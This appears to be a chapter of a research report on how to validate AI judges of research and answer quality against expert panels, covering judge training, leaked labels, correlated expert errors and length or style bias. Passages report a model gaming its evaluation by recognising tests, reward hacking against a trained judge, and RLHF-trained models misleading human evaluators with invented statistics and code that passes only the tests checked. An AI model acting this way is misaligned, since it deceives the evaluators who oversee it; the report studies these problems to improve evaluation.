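A laboratory can also raise a model's agreement with experts by training it on their ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) did this with Qwen 3.6-27B and LMCA, the dataset of rated critiques. The team had the model rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, then averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Training shifted those probabilities towards the expert's rating, penalising distant misses more than near ones.

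The team trained on some critiques and tested on others, using five splits. Agreement with the experts improved in every split, and training closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, the ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through 343 critiques, and to 0.053 after twelve passes through only 262.

Most of the improvement came from critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless. On one split, Qwen rated 29% of the model-written ones at 0.9 or higher before training, compared with 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it rated none of either kind that highly. Fluent, confident prose may have raised Qwen's ratings. But judge models had also helped select the model-written critiques for LMCA, and that selection favoured critiques that such judges overrate.

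The team tested Qwen on reworded critiques to see whether it had only learned to distrust a certain style, and the improvement persisted. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed after three passes, but error on the translations fell from 0.098 to 0.055 on the split with longer training. The model evidently learned more than the original wording, though the team notes that it could still be using superficial cues that survive rewording.

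A low score does not necessarily show that a model is incapable of making the judgements experts make. Qwen moved much closer to the experts after training on a few hundred ratings. A builder can check whether another model's low score reflects inability by training it on a similarly small set.

After training, though, a high score is weaker evidence that the model independently shares the experts' judgement. Since one person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of LMCA, the training and test ratings both reflect Cooper's standards. A model that learned those standards would improve on the held-out critiques even if it got no closer to other experts. Comparing the model's ratings with a second rater's, before and after training, would show how much of the gain extends beyond agreement with Cooper.

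Training on the panel's ratings also makes drift harder to track. If a new version of a model was trained on them and the previous version was not, agreement with the panel may rise only on material like the benchmark's. The same can happen without such training if a laboratory makes several versions and keeps the one that scores best.

An unchanged score can also conceal a problem if the trained judge becomes a reward model, a model whose ratings guide the training of another. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* suggests this as a next step and predicts reward hacking, in which the second model exploits the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. Training could push the second model towards critiques that the judge approves but experts would reject, while the judge's agreement with experts on the old critiques stayed high. Experts would have to rate some of the new critiques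 to detect this.

### Leaked labels and recognised tests

A model can score high without any judgment if the labels were in its training data. This is unlikely for TASTE's published scores because all 19 models came out before the benchmark did, most scored near chance, and Baig and colleagues share the data only on request. Later models may have been trained on the data, so a sudden rise in their scores would need to be checked on pairs that have never been shared.

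Suspicions of memorisation need checking too. The post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* lists Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a certain safety paper, but a commenter pointed out that the model came out in October 2025 and the paper in December. The model could have memorised the paper only if an earlier draft was in circulation. A memorisation test that flags a model released before the paper is probably detecting something else, such as an ability to guess what the paper's researchers would do next.

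Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's reasoning, in its written chain of thought, about how graders will score or reward it. The card cautions that finding no failures in its evaluations does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

A model can easily recognize TASTE as a test, because the main prompt says that a researcher has already scored the proposals. It could then give the expected answers on TASTE and apply other criteria when a manager asks it to screen real applications. Reading the model's reasoning may reveal this, but only if the model writes it down. A builder could instead mix expert-rated proposals into the model's ordinary screening work and compare its agreement with the experts there to its TASTE score. Clearly lower agreement would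 show that the TASTE score does not carry over to ordinary work, although a different prompt or a longer list of proposals could also cause the drop.

### Scores on other benchmarks

An explanation of a model's score also has to fit the model's results on other benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 led the Conceptual Reasoning Index in August 2026 but scored 51% on TASTE that month. Opus 4.8, the stronger judge that the trained Qwen model was approaching on LMCA, scored 55% on TASTE. Neither model can be generally incapable of evaluating research arguments. They may lack the knowledge of the field that TASTE requires, or its labels may depend more on the tastes of a few researchers.

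*Reliability without Validity* (June 2026) likewise finds that an AI judge's standing changes from one benchmark to another. A model's standing can also change when it moves from tests to work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that led its index of general capability.

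A laboratory that wants a model to screen proposals therefore learns little from the model's agreement with experts on philosophical arguments. It needs expert ratings of proposals like the ones it receives, and it should compare them with the model's ratings under the prompt and effort setting it will use in practice.

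## Errors that experts share

Even if a laboratory collects expert ratings of the actual proposals it receives and proves that a model disagrees with them, the model is wrong only if the experts are right. People usually trust a panel more than a single expert because individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but this happens only if the panel's members make different mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

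The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the favourable case in 1785. A group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and one of the answers is correct. The theorem has two premises. Each voter is right with the same probability $p$, which is greater than one half, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. It follows that the majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters $n$ grows. Its probability of being right,

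$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

approaches 1. Nine experts who are each right 70% of the time produce a majority that is right 90% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that in politics the problem is often an ambiguous question rather than the lack of a right answer. Comparisons of research proposals have the same problem, since "better" could mean more likely to work or more important if it works. The examples below assume that the question has one meaning and one right answer.

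Independence is the weaker of the two premises. Suppose the nine experts share a misconception that affects a fifth of the items, and each expert is right only 20% of the time on those items and 82.5% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall.

| Items | Share of test | Each expert right | Majority right | At least 7 of 9 votes for one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 80% | 82.5% | 99% | 80% |
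| Misconception | 20% | 20% | 2% | 74% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 80% | 79% |

The majority's accuracy falls from 90% to about 80%. The last column shows a bigger problem for a benchmark builder, which is that the experts are nearly as united when they are wrong as when they are right. If their errors were independent, keeping only the items with at least seven votes for one answer would cut the share of wrong labels from 10% to about 1%. With the misconception, the same filter cuts it only from 20% to 19%. Filters like TASTE's remove noise from the labels but can leave almost all the shared errors in place.

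Adding experts would not raise accuracy either. A panel of a thousand would be wrong on nearly all the items where experts share an error and right on nearly all the rest, so its accuracy would stay at 80%.

Applying the theorem to each kind of item separately does not rescue it. Among the misconception items, the experts err independently, but each is right less than half the time, so the competence premise fails. Across all items, each expert is right 70% of the time, which meets the competence premise, but their errors are no longer independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between the two premises, which real problems almost never satisfy together. It favours a weaker version of the theorem, in which experts only tend to be competent. Larger groups still do better under this version, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that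 the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that the circumstances favour neither answer. In the example, that limit is 80%.

### Effective panel size

The design effect, which showed how little repeated proposals add to a test, also applies to experts. If the errors of any two experts have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ experts are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

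independent ones. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.3 count as $10/3.7 \approx 2.7$. A hundred count as about 3.3, which is also the limit for a panel of any size, $1/\rho$.

The misconception produces a correlation of this size. Two of the nine experts are both right on $0.2 \times 0.2^2 + 0.8 \times 0.825^2 \approx 55\%$ of items, compared with 49% if they were independent. Therefore

$$\rho = \frac{0.5525 - 0.49}{0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.30.$$

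The nine experts are equivalent to about 2.7 independent experts. A majority vote of three independent experts would be right 78% of the time, close to the 80% in the table.

The formula describes how noisy the panel's average is, which does not by itself determine how often the majority is right. Another group of experts might always be right on three eighths of the items and right 52% of the time on the rest. They too would be right 70% of the time overall, and their errors would correlate at 0.26. A majority of nine would be right on only 72% of items, but most of its mistakes would come with split votes, and a large enough panel would get almost everything right. A builder who knows only the correlation cannot tell whether experts are making errors because the items are hard, as in this example, or because the items are misleading, as they are for the experts with the misconception.

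### What shared errors do to a score

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy and $c$ the panel's. On items with two possible answers, the model and the panel agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, their expected agreement is

$$A = ac + (1-a)(1-c).$$

With a panel that is 80% accurate, this becomes $A = 0.2 + 0.6a$. A perfect model scores 80%, and each additional point of accuracy raises the score by only 0.6 points. If the model's errors are correlated with the panel's, the score also includes a term $2\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the covariance between the model being right and the panel being right. This term can make a less accurate model score higher than a more accurate one.

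| Model | Accuracy | Agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 80% |
| Makes half of the panel's mistakes and no others | 90% | 90% |
| Errs independently of the panel | 90% | 74% |
| Makes all of the panel's mistakes and no others | 80% | 100% |

The least accurate model in the table gets the highest score. If a laboratory gradually corrected the mistakes this model shares with the panel, the model's score would fall from 100% to 80%, and the laboratory would probably conclude that the model was getting worse.

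Comparing the model with a held-out expert does not solve this problem. Suppose a tenth expert, with the same misconception and 70% accuracy as the other nine, judges the items in the earlier example. This expert would match the majority of the nine on 81% of items, whereas a perfect model would match it on slightly less than 80%. The perfect model would therefore appear slightly worse than an expert who is wrong on 30% of items.

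Medical researchers call this the problem of an imperfect reference standard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an infection, and the established test finds 70 of them with no false alarms. A new test finds the same 70 and 25 more, also with no false alarms. If the new test is judged against the established one, 25 of its 95 positive results would count as false, although all 95 are correct.

If researchers know the accuracy of the reference, they can correct for it. Solving the agreement formula for the model's accuracy gives

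$$a = \frac{A - (1-c)}{2c-1}.$$

If a model scores 68% against a panel that is 80% accurate, the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is 80%. If the panel were 90% accurate, the estimate would be 72.5%. This correction is valid only if the model and the panel make errors independently, and it overestimates the model's accuracy when they share errors. For a model that copies every mistake of the 80% accurate panel, it gives an accuracy of 133%. That figure is clearly impossible, but weaker dependence between their errors would produce a plausible figure that was still too high.

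Medical researchers have also tried rechecking only the patients on whom two tests disagree, a practice known as discrepant analysis, which Alula Hadgu criticised in *The Lancet* in 1996. The recheck can correct the reference where the new test disagreed with it, but it misses the cases that both tests got wrong, so it tends to make the new test look more accurate than it is. Emery Cooper's recheck of LMCA ratings against AI judges has the same limitation. Finding shared errors would require rechecking a random sample of the agreements too.

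### Why experts make the same mistakes

Experts can make the same mistake without speaking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three kinds of common cause, which are shared evidence, shared influences on how people see a problem (such as concepts and methods), and shared conditions that affect judgement (such as noise or heat). A secret ballot prevents one vote from influencing another but doesn't remove any of these causes. For this reason, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence. Which notion applies depends on how people interact and what they have all seen.

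AI safety is a small field, and many of its researchers learned from the same papers and the same few teachers. If an influential paper reports that a technique fails, but a bug caused the failure, many researchers will mark down proposals that use the technique. TASTE's raters also worked under the same tight time limit, so most of them would miss a flaw that takes an hour to find. A polished presentation can mislead many readers in the same direction.

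Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels resemble a jury that has heard one set of witnesses. The jurors' votes are connected to the truth only through the evidence they share. Adding jurors gives a better estimate of what people conclude from that evidence, but it cannot correct misleading testimony. If a proposal omits a fact that would justify rejecting it, ten readers of the same text may judge it no more accurately than three.

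Discussion and deference make experts' errors more dependent still. In one classical model, each expert copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose that the leader of a nine-expert panel is right 70% of the time, and that each of the other eight copies the leader half the time and otherwise judges independently with the same accuracy. The majority is then right 73% of the time, barely more often than a single expert. Discussion can clear up misreadings, but it makes a panel's agreement less informative when junior members adopt a senior colleague's opinion without learning the reasons for it.

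### Agreement from models

Language models learn from text that experts wrote, and developers often train them further on answers that people rated highly. A model can therefore pick up a field's misconceptions along with its knowledge, so its agreement with experts may not be independent support for their opinion.

Suppose that a panel and a model are each right on 80% of items and err independently. When they agree, the probability that the panel is right rises from 80% to 94%. If the model repeats the panel's answer half the time and answers independently the other half, agreement raises the probability only to 86%. If the model always repeats the panel's answer, the probability stays at 80%.

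When a model sometimes repeats the panel's answers, its disagreements keep their value as evidence better than its agreements do. In both of the first two cases, a disagreement lowers the probability that the panel is right to 50%, because the model can disagree only when it judges for itself. Real models don't switch so neatly between copying and judging, but when a model has learned from the same sources as the experts, its disagreements still deserve a closer look than its agreements.

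Agreement among several models has the same weakness. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The first three columns of the table give average correlations between pairs of raters. The last column estimates how closely the models' shared opinion follows the human raters', using the attenuation formula with the average correlation within each group as the reliability of one rater.

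| What the raters judged | Two people | Two models | A model and a person | Shared opinions, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

On the first two criteria, the models agreed with one another about as well as people agreed with one another, but they agreed with people much less. Most of this gap disappeared on task quality, which involved constraints that a rater could verify. Adding models to a panel would average out their individual noise and bring the panel closer to the models' own consensus, but on linguistic acceptability that consensus correlates with the human one at only about 0.58.

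In a second dataset, models and people chose the better of two answers giving medical advice. The models agreed with each other more than with people (Cohen's kappa of 0.445 versus 0.128). Training three open models on human labels made them use a wider range of scores but hardly brought their judgements closer to people's. The Qwen judge trained on LMCA improved much more, so the small improvement here may depend on the material or the training.

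The study cannot show that the people were right where the models differed from them. One of its five models is GPT-4, which is now old, and newer models may match people's judgements more closely. The study does show that a builder cannot replace missing experts with a committee of models and treat the committee's agreement as evidence of expert consensus without first comparing the committee with people on the same kind of judgement.

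### A forecast that two professions got wrong

Economists and machine learning experts agreed on the likely result of a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, but the measurement contradicted them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well. The developers listed the tasks before a random draw decided, for each one, whether they could use AI tools.

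| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, forecast | −24% |
| Developers, estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The forecasters had detailed information about the study and the projects, and METR offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy. If their errors had been independent and centred on zero, the average of the 54 forecasts would have been close to the measured result, but it was off by 57 percentage points. None of the machine learning experts forecast a slowdown, and three quarters of them expected AI to save at least 20% of the time.

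Before the trial, the economists' forecast would have seemed to corroborate the machine learning experts', since the two groups' averages were only one point apart. But both groups probably knew much of the same evidence. Earlier experiments had found that AI sped up coding by 21% and 56%, and models were doing well on coding benchmarks. Those experiments used artificial tasks, whereas METR's developers worked on mature projects with an average of more than a million lines of code. An early-2025 benchmark anchored to the experts' forecasts would have marked down a model for predicting a slowdown.

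The measured result has a wide interval, from 2% to 39% more time, and applies to experienced developers working in familiar code. Becker and colleagues warn against extending it to other settings. But even the low end of that interval is about 40 points from the experts' average forecasts, so sampling error can't explain much of the gap.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest and where AI would help most. Their predictions of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most. But they were wrong about whether AI helped on average, and a measure based only on rankings would not have detected that error.

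#### Later measurements

AI tools have improved a lot since then, and the measured effect has probably reversed. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated the change in completion time at −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%).

These figures probably understate the benefit. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that more developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks for that reason. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

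Newer estimates are larger but harder to compare with the original forecasts. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of three times. The respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, during the first trial, which found a slowdown. The survey respondents and the trial's developers were different people doing different work, but METR notes that the developers overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew of that finding, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

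Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the volume of code to estimate in July that coding agents had more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic. Others at METR disagree. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, found that people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how fast people would have worked without AI.

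Experts in 2025 may therefore have been wrong about the tools they were asked about but roughly right about the tools of a year or two later. An anchor needs to record when experts were asked as well as what they were asked. Otherwise, later evidence will seem to confirm a forecast that was wrong when they made it.

### Remedies

#### More varied panels

A benchmark builder can recruit experts who are less likely to share mistakes. If a panel of ten has two groups of five, with an error correlation of 0.3 within each group and 0.1 between them, it counts as 3.7 independent experts, compared with 2.7 if the correlation were 0.3 between every pair.

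Variety also makes shared errors easier to see. Suppose that four of the nine experts with the misconception are replaced by people from another field, who don't share it but are right only 65% of the time on every item. The majority's accuracy rises only from 80% to 81%, but the chance that at least seven of the nine agree on the wrong answer to a misconception item falls from 74% to 20%. The builder can then see that the item is disputed and investigate it, unless a filter has removed it.

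The builder should look for people who have relied on different evidence, such as researchers who have tried a technique themselves and others who know it only from papers. Different job titles don't guarantee different mistakes, as the economists and machine learning experts showed, and outsiders who know too little will add more error than they remove.

#### Independent first ratings

Recording each expert's rating before any discussion, as TASTE did, prevents deference from affecting that rating. It also lets the benchmark's builder find the items on which a minority switched to the majority's view, and ask whether they had a good reason, such as noticing a misreading, or deferred to a well-known colleague. Independent first ratings don't remove errors that the experts already shared, because people who have read the same misleading paper will make the same mistake even without talking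 to each other.

#### Statistical models of the experts

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the right answers and the experts' error rates together, using several anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients. The method starts from a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It estimates each expert's error rates by comparing their answers with the provisional ones, recalculates the provisional answers with more weight on the experts who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results settle. If there are two equally likely answers and each expert errs equally often in both directions, an expert of accuracy $p$ gets a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. One expert who is right 90% of the time then outweighs two who are right 70% of the time, but not three.

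This is a latent-class model, which treats the true answer as a hidden category behind the observed ratings. Hui and Walter developed a similar approach for medical tests in 1980, using two tests in two populations with different rates of disease. Both methods assume that errors are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed.

A shared misconception violates this assumption and can make the method assign high confidence to a wrong answer. If seven of nine experts choose the wrong answer and the method estimates each expert's accuracy at 70%, it will calculate odds of $(7/3)^5 \approx 69$ to 1 in favour of that answer. It will also give an expert who is always right about the same weight as a typical colleague, because both match the majority of the nine about equally often.

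Some latent-class models allow for related errors, but the ratings alone may not reveal how the errors are related. Albert and Dodd showed in 2004 that, with only a few medical tests, models with different assumptions about dependence can fit the data almost equally well but estimate different error rates. A few items with independently established answers can help researchers choose between the models.

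#### The "surprisingly popular" answer

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a method that can overrule a majority. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes, because they know the mistake is common. The actual majority for "yes" is smaller than people predict, so "no" is surprisingly popular. Across tests that included general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, choosing the surprisingly popular answer produced about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

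The method works when an informed minority knows that it is a minority, but it can also favor a misinformed minority. Suppose that 20% of a field believe a mistaken theory and predict that 30% of their colleagues do, while the other 80% predict that only 5% do. The average prediction is 10%, below the actual 20%, so the mistaken theory is surprisingly popular and the method selects it.

A benchmark builder could still collect these predictions with little extra effort by asking each rater what share of colleagues would make the same choice. Where the surprisingly popular answer differs from the majority's, the builder has reason to examine the item, but not yet to reverse its label. The same applies when a model correctly predicts the experts' choice but makes the opposite one, since the model could resemble either kind of minority.

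Neither this method nor any reweighting of votes can produce an answer that nobody on the panel gave. None of METR's 54 machine learning experts forecast a slowdown, so a panel of only those experts would have needed a measurement to discover it.

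## Surface features that experts reward

Experts can also make the same mistake when they all favour an answer because it is long, neatly formatted or confident in tone. This bias is easier to study than a shared misconception, because an experimenter can change an answer's length or tone without changing its claims.

### How presentation enters the answer key

Suppose that expert $j$'s rating of answer $i$ has three parts:

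$$J_{ij} = q_i + w_j s_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, $s_i$ is the amount of some surface feature such as length, $w_j$ is the weight expert $j$ gives to that feature, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. Averaging many experts' scores removes most of the noise and leaves $q_i + \bar{w}s_i$, so the experts' average weight $\bar{w}$ becomes part of the answer key. Reliability measures don't reveal this preference, because a second panel with the same taste would favour the same answers.

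For example, suppose experts compare pairs of answers and pick the better one 90% of the time when it is longer, but only 60% of the time when it is shorter. If the two cases are equally common, a judge that always picks the better answer agrees with the experts on 75% of pairs. A judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with them on 90% of the first kind and 40% of the second, or 65% overall. If the better answer is longer in 80% of pairs, the judges' agreement rates are 84% and 80%, a gap of only 4 points instead of 10. By the earlier formula for paired comparisons, the benchmark would then need about 980 pairs to distinguish the judges reliably, compared with about 390 when the two cases are equally common.

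The judge that uses only quality can also score lower than one that has learned the experts' bias toward longer answers. Suppose the 60% is an average over two equally common kinds of pair. Experts pick the shorter answer 80% of the time when it is clearly better and 40% of the time when it is only slightly better. A third judge picks the better answer in the clear cases and the longer one in the close cases.

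| Judge | Agreement if the better answer is longer in 50% of pairs | Agreement if it is longer in 80% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only quality | 75% | 84% |
| Sees only length | 65% | 80% |
| Shares the experts' weakness | 80% | 86% |

In the balanced set, the third judge is wrong on a quarter of the pairs and still scores five points more than the judge that is always right. A bigger panel widens the gap. If the key is the majority vote of nine such experts, the third judge scores about 93% and the judge that is always right scores about 81%, because on pairs where each expert is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time.

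If experts favored longer answers slightly more, a judge that always picked the better answer would appear to diverge from them without being wrong. Suppose experts picked the better answer 94% of the time when it was longer and 48% when it was shorter. The judge would then match the majority of nine experts on about 74% of pairs, while a held-out expert would match that majority on about 81%.

The mix of pairs matters this much in real tests too. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) finds that models judging answers about images tend to favour the more informative answer. That preference was misleading in 32% of the pairs in one benchmark, and the judges scored above 65%. In a balanced version, where it was misleading in half the pairs, they did only slightly better than guessing. A judge that always chose the more informative answer would score 68% on the original set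 and 50% on the balanced one, so most of the original score could have come from this preference.

The paper also defines a judge's length bias as its accuracy when the preferred answer is longer minus its accuracy when the preferred answer is shorter. The experts in the first example have a length bias of 30 points when measured against true quality.

### Confident tone and hidden errors

Two older experiments showed that presentation can hide errors from people whose job is to find them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had five models write answers under hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

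| Instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers had the order backwards. They thought the cautious answers were the least accurate, but the researchers found the fewest errors in them. Judging by the percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 answers of each kind, so their own ordering is uncertain. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much less likely to be due to chance.

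The instructions changed more than tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction (the table excludes them), and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. These changes may explain why the cautious answers had fewer errors, but not why the crowd workers thought they had more.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a model on such judgements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of, usually by using a second model to predict their approval. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages, with two different rewards, and another to write programs. People judged 250 items from each model before and after training, without knowing which version they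 were seeing.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the three to five tests that evaluators tried. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests, but rejected the program from before training, which passed 58%.

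When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. That makes the human-like rewards, rather than the training method, the likely cause.

The models were small ones from 2023, and the evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or ten minutes for a program. Evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more, but most panels, including TASTE's, also work under time limits.

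### Do qualified experts resist?

Experts also reward length. The cleanest evidence comes from a randomised trial in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023). The researchers made longer versions of ten reviews of conference papers without adding anything useful. They then randomly assigned conference participants to rate the quality of one version or the other. Participants gave the longer reviews significantly higher scores, and the difference must be due to the padding.

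In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI judges to rate deliberately flawed answers. Overall, answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Researchers who judge answers in their own field seem to care less about length than the general public does. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes from researchers who asked questions about the scientific literature and chose between two models' answers. It estimated how strongly answer length predicted the votes, after adjusting for the strength of the models, and compared the result with those of three arenas open to the public.

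| Arena | Coefficient on length |
|---|---|
| SciArena (researchers) | 0.141 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 |
| Vision Arena | 0.27 |
| Search Arena | 0.33 |

If two equally good answers differ by one unit on the length scale, the longer one has a 53.5% chance of winning with a coefficient of 0.141 and a 58% chance with a coefficient of 0.33. Expertise may not fully explain the difference, because SciArena also uses different questions and converts every answer to plain text before the vote.

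The researchers differed more from the public in how they treated citations. In Search Arena, irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as relevant ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). In SciArena, citations that supported the text helped (0.155), and irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt by about the same amount (−0.154), so the researchers must have paid some attention to what the citations said.

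The number of citations had little effect in SciArena, with a coefficient of 0.039. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reanalysed the platform's votes and found that more citations lowered an answer's chances by about 3.5% after controlling for citation diversity. It found no significant effect of length. The estimated effect of a surface feature depends on which other variables are in the statistical model, and an effect this small can change sign.

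*OmniScientist* (2025) describes the opposite pattern on another voting platform. For literature reviews, the number of citations was almost decisive when one answer had far more than the other, and selective answers with deeper analysis often lost. SciArena gives both models the same 30 sources, which probably keeps such large gaps rare. Experts may therefore be unaffected by a small difference in citations but swayed by a large one. But a literature review with five citations may be incomplete, so not all of this preference is bias.

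Clinicians tended to prefer longer answers in one study, but length itself may not be the reason. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians cast 1,571 votes on answers to their own medical questions. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. After the researchers adjusted for formatting and for which model wrote each answer, the coefficient on length was 0.118 and no longer significant. Its 95% interval, −0.073 to 0.322, includes both zero and the 0.25 found in Chatbot Arena, so the study can't show that clinicians are less swayed by length than the public is.

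Bold text helped an answer with the experts (0.631), and lists hurt it (−0.399). The French public seems to share the preference for bold text. Across about 137,000 votes on 116 models, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) identifies bold text and varied vocabulary as the most stable correlates of winning.

Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of their votes. They cited depth and detail in about a third of these, and accuracy in about a fifth. Nobody checked the answers against the correct ones, so Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians may prefer persuasive answers that are wrong.

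Some AI judges of medical answers favour length much more visibly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how the same judge ranked different answers to the same question, adjusting for which model wrote them. Answers twice as long tended to rank 1.3 places higher on one set of questions and about three places higher for six-turn conversations. If the clinicians on a benchmark ignore length, a judge like this will disagree with them because of its own bias. Its low score would then reveal a real divergence, and the clinicians would probably be right. A benchmark builder has to measure how much both the experts and the model favour length before deciding whose bias caused the disagreement.

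### Rewriting the answers

The most direct correction is to change the style of the answers and keep their content fixed. The builder can put every answer into one plain format before the experts see it, as SciArena does with the help of a language model. To measure how much length affects the experts' judgments, the builder can instead prepare a short and a padded version of each answer. Some experts then compare the padded version of the better answer with the short version of the worse one, while others compare the short version of the better answer with the padded version of the worse one.

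Suppose experts choose the better answer 90% of the time when it is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. If we treat all pairs as alike, half the sum (1.30) measures the effect of quality, and half the difference (0.90) measures the effect of length. With answers of equal length, these experts would choose the better one about 79% of the time. The effect of length is more than two thirds as large as the effect of quality, which should worry the benchmark's builder.

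Rewriting has two main problems. The first is that the rewriter may change the content by dropping a qualification or adding an explanation, so somebody needs to compare the claims in both versions. The second is that presentation is sometimes part of an answer's quality. In MedArena, 60% of the reasons clinicians gave for their votes on patient communication concerned presentation and clarity. A letter that a patient cannot follow is bad even if every sentence is true. Before removing a feature, the builder has to decide whether users of the answers need it.

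Another option is to leave the answers unchanged and compare only those of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026) did this for pairs of medical models on 516 questions. For two models whose answers were already nearly equal in length, keeping only the pairs of answers within 20% of each other's length lowered one model's win rate from 58.8% to 56.9% with one AI judge and from 52.8% to 48.1% with another. Length therefore explained little of the result with the first judge. With the second, the model went from slightly ahead to slightly behind, but a difference that small could easily be noise.

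For four other models, however, the new version typically wrote 2.4 to 3.9 times as much as the old one, and only 6 to 50 questions per model had answers of similar length. A win rate has a standard error of about 7 points with 50 questions and about 20 points with 6. Matching is therefore least precise when the lengths differ greatly, which is when the builder most needs it.

### Regression with style terms

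Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, corrects for style statistically. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced what the site calls style control. The site's ordinary ranking gives each model a strength $\beta$ and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends on the difference between their strengths. Style control adds terms for the difference in style:

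$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

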